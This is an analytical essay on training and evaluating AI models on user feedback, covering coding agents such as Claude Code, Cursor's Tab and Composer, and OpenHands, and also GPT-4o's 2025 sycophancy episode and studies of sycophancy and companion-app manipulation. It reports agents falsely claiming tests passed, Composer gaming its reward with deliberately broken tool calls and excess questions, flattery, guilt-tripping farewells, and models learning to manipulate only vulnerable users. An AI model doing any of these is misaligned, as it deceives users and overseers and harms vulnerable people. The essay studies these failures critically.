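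Experienced users let Claude Code do more without asking, and also interrupt it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all its actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. If both were measures of satisfaction, the first increase would suggest that experienced users are more satisfied and the second that they are less. Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and can refuse a bad one without interrupting, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may also arise because people who disliked working this way probably left before their 750th session.

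Interruptions can still be informative within a stable group. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

How often users give up also depends on their expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that when sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 19% of those run by users who seemed to be novices at the task failed without producing a line of code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. A company that attracts more beginners will probably see more abandoned sessions even if its agent stays the same.

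Approvals contain much less information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic concludes that approval can become a habit. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

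If ordinary users behaved like the testers, they would approve 86% of dangerous commands and about 97% of safe ones. Safe commands would be only about 1.13 times as likely to be approved as dangerous ones, so an approval would be weak evidence that a command was safe. Real users may be more careful, because the testers were not risking their own projects. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have by default used an automatic check instead of asking the user, so user approvals are becoming rarer.

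### A good report of failed work

Suppose the agent writes, "Expired codes are now refused, and all tests pass", but it never ran the tests, and the website still accepts expired codes. The developer doesn't interrupt the agent, replies "Perfect!" and commits the code, so the feedback is positive.

Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, uses the word "bluffing" for cases in which an agent presents unfinished work as complete when it could have disclosed the gap. It found this rarer than openly leaving part of a task undone. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions and found that even frontier models sometimes claimed checks they had never performed. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Such sessions are rare, but users' reactions are least useful as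 feedback in them, because the users are reacting to the false report.

The trajectory can expose such failures. A program can check whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit and whether they passed. The Signals framework and TRACE both use failed tool calls in this way. Arena's current ranking of agents combines four signals (Arena's help page). Three come from users: whether they confirm that the task is done, whether they praise or complain, and whether a correction leads to a satisfactory fix. The fourth comes from the computer and measures how often the agent's own mistakes make a command fail.

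Anthropic's study of expertise counts a session as a "verified success" only if a language model judges that it succeeded and there is hard evidence, such as a matching commit or passing tests. But the user's explicit confirmation also counts as evidence, so the developer's "Perfect!" might help to verify the false report. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers are more likely to say when they get what they asked for. Anthropic cannot see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

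### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor Tab suggests a developer's next edit, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. Accepting a suggestion is better evidence that the developer wanted the code than accepting 80 lines written by an agent, because the suggestion is usually short and the developer often knows what they were about to type. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of these decisions to learn from.

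A model that always suggests something will often distract the developer. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, therefore set out to teach it when to stay silent. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

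0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion's average reward is positive only when p is above 25%. It is 0.15 at p = 40% and -0.15 at p = 10%. Below 25%, the model does better by showing nothing.

In general, if the reward is a for acceptance and −b for rejection, the threshold is b/(a + b). Rewards of 3 and −1 would give the same 25%, and an equal reward and penalty would give 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the file. Without accounting for length, a model could collect easy rewards by suggesting closing brackets.

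GitHub Copilot had used a separate filter for the same purpose. According to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, it scored each situation from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed the suggestion model itself with a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning. The model varies its behaviour at random, and training makes the choices that received more reward more likely. Each training update must be calculated from choices made by the current version, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can make the next update. Releasing a version and collecting new data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

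The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed:

0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

Suppose users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before the change. They would now see 79 suggestions, accept about 30 and ignore 49 instead of 70. Having 30% fewer distractions is a real improvement. But someone looking only at the accept rate could conclude that Tab had become 28% more helpful, when developers were accepting about as many suggestions as before.

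### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, another of Cursor's models, reads files, runs commands and edits code for a user who has described a task. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on users' reactions in a cycle of about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
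3. The training program adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward.
4. Cursor tests the new version, partly on CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions.
5. If the new version has not become significantly worse, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

This method is useful because Cursor does not have to simulate the user. Developers usually train coding models in artificial environments, and a computer is much easier to imitate than the person directing it. As with Tab, the short cycle matters because feedback on an old version is a less reliable guide to improving the current one. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of them to make progress.

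An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Both user measures improved, though Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. If the changes are relative, an edit that persisted 60% of the time before would now persist about 61.4% of the time. The shorter wait may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages, but it is less likely to explain why people kept more edits. If Cursor built the reward from similar reactions, the test is also circular in the same way as Joachims's search engine. It shows that training improved the reactions it rewarded, but a separate test would be needed to show that the code improved.

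Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. The first was to make broken tool calls, such as invalid commands, on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained them. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard task pleases the user 20% of the time, for a reward of 1, and displeases the user 80% of the time, for a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Broken calls never received a penalty, so they replaced genuine attempts. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

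In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid penalties for risky edits, since part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not make asking less attractive as it became more frequent. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the decline and changed the reward. Meta's training on hearts made questions rarer instead, so whether an assistant asks too much or too little depends on how the reward treats questions.

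Both exploits are versions of doing nothing when success is unlikely, which Cursor had deliberately taught Tab to do. A developer carries on typing when Tab makes no suggestion, but one who has asked Composer for a feature doesn't get it.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more ways to exploit the reward, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want working software and are "less forgiving", so each attempt at cheating in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

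The last point is true but does not help much, because reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want. Composer's exploits are a better test of the claim, and they give it little support. Broken calls worked as exploits because Cursor discarded those examples, and questions worked because there was no edit to judge. Users may well have been annoyed in both cases, but their annoyance did not affect the part of the reward that mattered. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the excess questions through monitoring, but do not say how they found the broken calls.

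The claim is more convincing when users notice the cheating and the reward reflects it. A model might learn in simulation to pass a test by writing the expected answer into the program. If a developer's website then fails on the next customer's order, the developer will probably complain and remove the code. Live feedback would therefore penalise a trick that a simulation with weak tests would reward.

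Users don't provide this protection when they don't see the problem, such as the vulnerabilities in vibe-coded commits or a false claim that all tests passed. They may even reward the problem, as when Meta's users gave more hearts to an assistant that said goodbye too early. A simulation can do better in these cases because its designers can run a security scan or compare the agent's report with its actions every time.

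Cursor's tests before each release provide some of this outside checking, but they check for a significant decline, and a gradual decline could pass every time. If Composer edited 0.5% less often with each release, and Cursor released four versions a day, the editing rate would be 45% lower after 30 days. Comparing each version with one from several months earlier would reveal this drift.

### Predicting the ratings that users don't give

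Cursor does not publish how well its signals agree with users' own judgements. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, using more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent stopped working, users saw a prompt in the chat window to rate its performance from one to five stars. They rated only about 5% of sessions, which gave 1,747 rated trajectories with an average rating of 4.07.

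The researchers wanted to estimate satisfaction in the other 95%. They had language models compare well-rated and badly rated trajectories and propose features that told them apart, which experts then merged and refined. The 15 final features are of three kinds:

- The user's behaviour, including the number of messages and their mood
- The task and the agent's failures, such as misunderstanding an instruction or testing too little
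- Signs of progress, such as pushing code, which means uploading it to a shared copy of the project

They trained several standard models to predict ratings from these features, and compared them with language models that read the whole trajectory:

| Predictor | Correlation with ratings | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 1.07 |
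| Claude 4 as judge | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| o3 as judge | 0.22 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.14 | 2.05 |

The language models gave lower ratings than the users did, and o3 rarely gave five stars. The best predictor accounted for only about 8% of the variation in ratings (0.29²). The user's mood and code pushes were the most important features, but pushing code had a correlation of only 0.117 with satisfaction. The log therefore poorly predicts how satisfied any one user was.

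The predictions can still help in comparing two versions of an agent. For each version, the researchers estimate average satisfaction as

average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the average rating is 4.0, and the model predicts an average of 4.1 for rated sessions and 3.9 for unrated sessions. With λ = 0.5, the estimate becomes 4.0 + 0.5 × (3.9 − 4.1) = 3.9. The weight λ controls how much the predictions affect the estimate, and it should be small when they are poor. If the model's predictions are always half a star too high, the estimate is unaffected because the error cancels in the subtraction.

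The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike. They were similar on most features, but people who gave ratings had written more messages. If users who gave no rating were unhappier in ways the features don't capture, the estimate would be wrong.

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report that the method made confidence intervals 39.5% narrower on average, a surprisingly large reduction. With many more unrated than rated sessions, the width should shrink to about √(1 − r²) of its original size, where r is the correlation between predictions and ratings. An r of 0.29 would narrow the intervals by only 4%, and narrowing them by 40% would require an r of about 0.8. The intervals may be too narrow if the predictor was trained on some of the same rated sessions that the researchers used to correct it. This matters because two of the differences they found became statistically significant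 only with the predictions.

Users preferred an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to the same agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 5.86%, and to one on GPT-5 by 7.83%. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3.1%. Summarising the agent's earlier work sooner to save money did not noticeably lower satisfaction.

Users sent GPT-5 32% fewer messages, and its sessions had 16% fewer code pushes. The researchers infer that people gave up earlier, which is plausible given the lower ratings. Elsewhere they interpret many messages as a sign of friction in badly rated sessions and of engagement when users could see a plan. Each interpretation may be right, but none follows from the number of messages alone.

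### Where users and benchmarks disagree

The OpenHands ratings also differed from benchmark results. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching task types. The largest disagreement was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark and 17.9% lower with users. GPT-5 did much better both on the benchmark and with users at repairing the automated checks that run whenever someone changes a project.

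Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between rating differences and benchmark differences for the two Claude models, and a weak negative correlation for Claude against GPT-5, given as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. The seven published pairs of differences for that comparison give about +0.3. With seven points, some based on as few as 35 ratings, none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. The disagreements on particular tasks are more informative than the correlations.

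Disagreement between benchmarks and users does not show which is right. Benchmarks give the agent a complete task and no user, so they don't measure whether it explains itself well or recovers from a misunderstanding. Users notice those things but may overlook a bug that a benchmark would catch. They also had to wait for GPT-5 because the researchers ran it at a high level of reasoning, and experience with ChatGPT's router had already shown how much people dislike waiting.

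### Longer tasks and fewer verdicts

Jackson and colleagues reported that, during Composer's training, users usually responded to a suggested edit within an hour. They expect agents to work for several hours at a time in the future, which will make feedback rarer but "crisper", because users will judge a complete result. For example, a developer can test whether a finished checkout page refuses an expired code, but can't easily tell whether one of the agent's edits along the way was a good idea.

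A single user verdict on hundreds of actions provides little information for training. If a user rejects a checkout page the agent built, the mistake may be in the first plan or the last command. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) supplement sparse feedback with 24 features that can be read from any trajectory, whether or not the user gave feedback. They trained a critic, a model that scores an agent's work, to predict these features together with the few real outcomes they had. When an agent made eight attempts at a programming problem, choosing with the critic raised the success rate by 15.9 points over choosing at random, on problems where some attempts succeeded and others failed. The critic also allowed early stopping, with 83% fewer attempts. The problems came from SWE-bench, which checks solutions with tests, so the gain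 does not depend on user satisfaction.

Longer tasks are also a problem for a five-hour cycle. If a task takes six hours, Cursor will have replaced the model before the user sees the result, so the user's feedback will apply to an old version. Cursor would have to slow the cycle or learn from older data, which Jackson and colleagues say increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

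A verdict on the whole is crisp only if the user examines the whole. Someone who returns to 5,000 new lines of code may try the main feature and accept the rest. How much the user had to do along the way is therefore worth recording as well. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions with a simulated user, reports the amount of correction an agent needed separately from whether its work was correct. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, combine the two in one score:

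share of goals met × (messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

Both counts leave out the opening request. Suppose the real user sent one further message. A new agent asks a question before it starts, so the simulated user sends two messages, and the agent meets every goal. It scores 1 × 2/3, or 0.67. Another agent guesses instead, needs only one message and meets 60% of the goals, so it scores 0.60. Asking the question raises the score only slightly, although in a task of several hours it could save the user an afternoon of repairs. Composer asked too many questions when there was no penalty for asking, but an agent trained on this score might ask too few.

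## Whether pleasing users serves them

A woman tells an assistant that she skipped her brother's wedding party and asks whether she was wrong. The assistant could say that she had every right to stay away, or it could ask how her brother saw it and suggest that she call him. If she gives the first reply a thumbs-up, a company that trains on her reaction will make such replies more common for everyone.

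The argument for training on reactions like hers has three premises:

1. Users' reactions show what they like.
2. What users like is good for them.
3. Both of these stay true when a company trains a model to get the reactions.

Reactions averaged over many people show roughly what users like, but they are a poor guide to any one conversation. The other two premises are harder to defend.

### The case for trusting users

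The woman may have good reason to prefer the first reply. Her brother has humiliated her in public for years, which a paid rater who reads her message does not know. Users also know why they want an answer, how much they already understand, and how much detail they can stand. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

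Defenders of user feedback can concede that users are sometimes wrong. If users don't decide what counts as a good reply, staff, raters or outside experts will, and they don't have to live with the result. Overruling users for their own good is paternalistic, and the people doing it can also be wrong. Users may even be acting sensibly when they leave a decision to the assistant, as when someone with no interest in hotels lets it pick one.

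This case is strongest for things like length, format and tone, where users can see whether they got what they wanted. It is weaker for advice. The woman asked because she was unsure whether she had behaved badly, so she wanted an outside view. If she likes the reply only because it agrees with her, it has failed by her own standard.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the failure, reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

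OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

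A small shift in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply's lead is

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

The honest reply scores higher than the flattering one as long as the weight w is below one third. At w = 0.30 the honest reply scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69, while at w = 0.35 they score 0.695 and 0.705. Above one third, training favours flattery, even though the honest reply still scores higher on the primary signal by the same margin.

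Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers (Willison, 2025).

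The A/B test was also partly circular, as Joachims's evaluation had been, because OpenAI had just trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings and the test used thumbs ratings as a measure. The other measures were side-by-side preferences and usage.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback was among the evidence that alerted the company, so users' judgement deserves some credit. People may enjoy being called brilliant at first but tire of it with repetition. This is consistent with OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

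OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, test for sycophancy before each release, and let volunteers try some versions early. Most importantly, it said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, could now block a release on qualitative evidence alone, even if the A/B tests looked good.

### Training on side-by-side choices

The thumbs reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' tastes long before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, The Wall Street Journal, December 2025) reports that ChatGPT showed some users two replies and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal, a method staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

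Asking users to choose between two replies avoids some of the faults of thumbs-up ratings. Polite and grumpy users alike have to pick one, and both replies answer the same request, so a model can't do well just by recognising a cheerful subject. But comparisons still reflect preferences that most people share, including a liking for replies that agree with them.

People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena). These versions also raised the number of daily users, an increase one person called a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued to rely on them for later updates.

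Two things could explain the gap between these results. The internal tests may have missed real improvements, since a model can become clearer and more pleasant to use without getting better at science. Or users may have preferred replies that were no better for them. Both could easily be true, and a count of daily users can't distinguish between them.

By the end of 2025, families were suing OpenAI over suicides and delusions that they linked to GPT-4o. OpenAI and some others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such illness, and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. When the less effusive GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, so many users objected that OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. One user wrote that the bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success". In a December memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,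 asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the Journal, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it.

### Advice that agrees

The GPT-4o episode shows that users can like a sycophantic model, but it does not show how the model affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in the same experiments.

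The researchers first measured how often models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The human figure is zero because of how the posts were chosen, so the comparison makes people look harsher than they are, but the models still disagreed with the community about half the time.

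In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel | Live chat about a real one |
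|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the supportive version, which left them less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

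The experiments in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) have no neutral condition, which makes their effects harder to attribute. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect users' dislike of being condemned, and the condemnation may also explain some of the difference in their willingness to apologise. A tactful reply that raised the other person's point of view might have scored as well as the flattering one. The conflicts in the live chats were deliberately ambiguous, so nobody knew who had been in the right, and the supportive chatbot was presumably correct for some participants. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm because outsiders had judged the writer to be at fault, though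 by the standards of one American-leaning forum.

In the imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and chatty and others neutral. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not reduce its influence either, although they trusted it less. Removing the emojis and exclamation marks from a sycophantic model's replies will make them less irritating, but a drily worded reply telling a user she did nothing wrong would probably influence her just as much.

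### Approval now and regret later

Experiments last minutes, and their participants know they are in a study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant Claude. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead the user to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that is not their own, or act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, and Claude writing every message in a user's courtship and specifying how many hours to wait before sending each one.

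Claude itself classified about 1.5 million conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of them. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 such cases.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held across subjects, so the difference is not due only to people rating more generously when they talk about their feelings.

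They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The results differed by type:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of positive ratings |
|---|---|
| The user adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user accepted a value judgement that was not their own | Well below average |
| The user acted against their own values | Well below average |

People who had sent a message that Claude wrote and then told Claude "it wasn't me" were unhappy, while people who had come to believe in a conspiracy mostly still believed in it and were grateful. Users seem able to report a harm once they recognise it, but it is hard for someone who holds a false belief to recognise that it is false.

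The below-average ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifier often identified these cases because the user expressed regret, so it partly selected for unhappy people. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings might reflect a real and lasting wish to defer to the assistant. This is plausible for someone who asks for help wording a difficult letter, but much less so for someone who has come to believe that intelligence agencies are following them.

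### Pressure at the point of leaving

Companion apps offer a simpler test of whether more use means more benefit, because a person who says goodbye has made clear that they want to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies to such goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. They used GPT to play the user and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" after four replies from the companion.

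Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving. Others pressed the user to answer questions, or carried on as though the user had not said goodbye.

Suppose a user who meant to stop at eleven stays until twenty past to console an AI companion. The log shows a longer conversation with more messages, which would have counted as a success under Chai's reward for continuing, even though it was not one by the user's own account. Engagement here fails to measure enjoyment as well as benefit, since people may answer a guilt-inducing message without enjoying it.

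The replies alone don't show why the apps behave this way. Such farewells could come from training for long conversations, a character written to be clingy, or training data that included many romantic novels. Whatever the cause, a company that compares versions by session length has a reason to keep the farewells.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

The studies of Claude and of advice examined models as they were, so they do not show what happens if a company trains harder on user reactions. No company could ethically carry that experiment through on its customers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) instead used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, in settings that resemble practical use.

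The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In some runs, only 2% of users were open to manipulation, and the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else.

This follows from how the reward is calculated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest replies please 60% of all users, while manipulative replies please 90% of the vulnerable 2% but only 40% of the others, who see through the manipulation.

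| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60% |
| Manipulates everyone | 41% |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable | 60.6% |

Manipulating everyone is a bad policy, so training discourages it. Manipulating only vulnerable users gains 0.6 points, and with enough data even that small gain makes the behavior worth learning if the model can distinguish these users from others by what they write.

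Ordinary checks would miss this behavior. With the same numbers, an A/B test would show a slight improvement. Because only 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a reviewer who read 100 at random would have a 13% chance of seeing none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰). Otherwise the reviewer would see about two, which would probably end with the user thanking the assistant. Expert testers who are not vulnerable would get honest replies every time. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's testers could feel that something was off because GPT-4o flattered them too.

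The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided how their simulated users would respond. The effect would be smaller if real vulnerable people are harder to identify, or if they later leave because they were manipulated. The study also used models from 2024, but more capable models should be better at guessing from a few messages who will welcome flattery, so progress since then is not a reason to worry less.

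Sharma and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then scored the answers with a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons, in this case to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. A reward can therefore include human preferences without pushing a model towards the replies that users rate too highly, although this one did not push the model away from them either. Picking the best of 32 answers is also much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, which repeatedly updates the model to raise its score.

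### Four remedies

**Longer-term satisfaction** was the first remedy OpenAI named, though its statement does not explain how the company would measure it. Return visits are the obvious candidate, and at Bing they revealed damage that search counts had hidden. They look much less useful for detecting sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the model that agreed with them, and daily use of ChatGPT rose when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on user signals. The participants only stated an intention, and daily use does not measure satisfaction, but both results count against the hope that users will drift away from a flattering assistant. Asking people after some months whether the assistant has been good for them would be a better measure, but it would be slow and expensive.

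Ratings collected after the outcome is known would let the woman take into account whether she has spoken to her brother again. The low ratings from people who regretted sending Claude's messages suggest that people can judge advice differently in hindsight, but this evidence is limited because the researchers found many of these people through their regret. The method doesn't help with people who still hold a false belief, because they never learn the outcome. It also suits some tasks better than others, since a person knows within a day whether a script deleted the wrong customers but may never know whether a friendship would have survived a different letter.

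A separate check that can veto a release is the safeguard best supported by an actual failure. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed something was off, but no rule let them stop the launch. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy, although one can clearly be built, since Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in eleven models with published datasets. They also propose that regulators require such audits, because companies have little commercial reason to reduce a behaviour that users reward.

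Williams and Carroll tried adding safeguards during training, either through safety training or by using a language model to filter out bad replies. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler manipulation that the filter did not catch. A model can't learn to evade a check that is applied only after training. But if developers retrain each rejected model until one passes, they are selecting for models that pass, so the check needs new cases and people who are free to object to things it doesn't measure.

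Using the signals only to find problems gives up most of the commercial gain but avoids most of the danger, because nothing trains the model to produce the signal. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Chen and colleagues tested simple rules on agent trajectories and found some evidence that such signals lead reviewers to useful cases. But a team that read only complaints would have missed most of the false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' data, because the users were pleased. Reviewers also need to read some of the warmest conversations, particularly those about relationships, health and grievances. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they used ratings to study Claude's behaviour. They found a rise in disempowering conversations during 2025 that average approval would not have revealed, but they could not establish the cause.

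A company can combine these remedies, and none requires it to ignore its users. But delayed ratings take time to collect, a veto blocks some launches, and a company that stops training on approval may lose users to a rival that continues.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about engagement

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't treat engagement as a goal in itself. Before the April update, OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune pointed out at the time. In August 2025, OpenAI added that it judged ChatGPT less by time spent than by whether people did what they came to do, though it also tracked how often they returned. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real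 interest.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in what they say about return visits. OpenAI treats them as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. For Anthropic, the reason for returning is what matters, so a person who comes back out of compulsion does not count in Claude's favour. Anthropic's standard is better in principle but harder to check, because logs don't distinguish between the two kinds of visit. A stated aim also does not settle how a model behaves. The study by Sharma and colleagues, two of whose four authors were at Anthropic, found the disempowering conversations among conversations with Claude.

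OpenAI's internal priorities have also changed. The goals in the December 2025 memo included making better use of user signals and reaching the top of LM Arena. A year later, executives told staff to treat revenue growth as their "North Star", according to a Bloomberg report described by Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*. Revenue and engagement can conflict, since a subscriber on a flat fee costs less to serve if they use the product less. But someone who depends on an assistant is unlikely to cancel, so a revenue target does not remove the incentive to please users even when doing so harms them.
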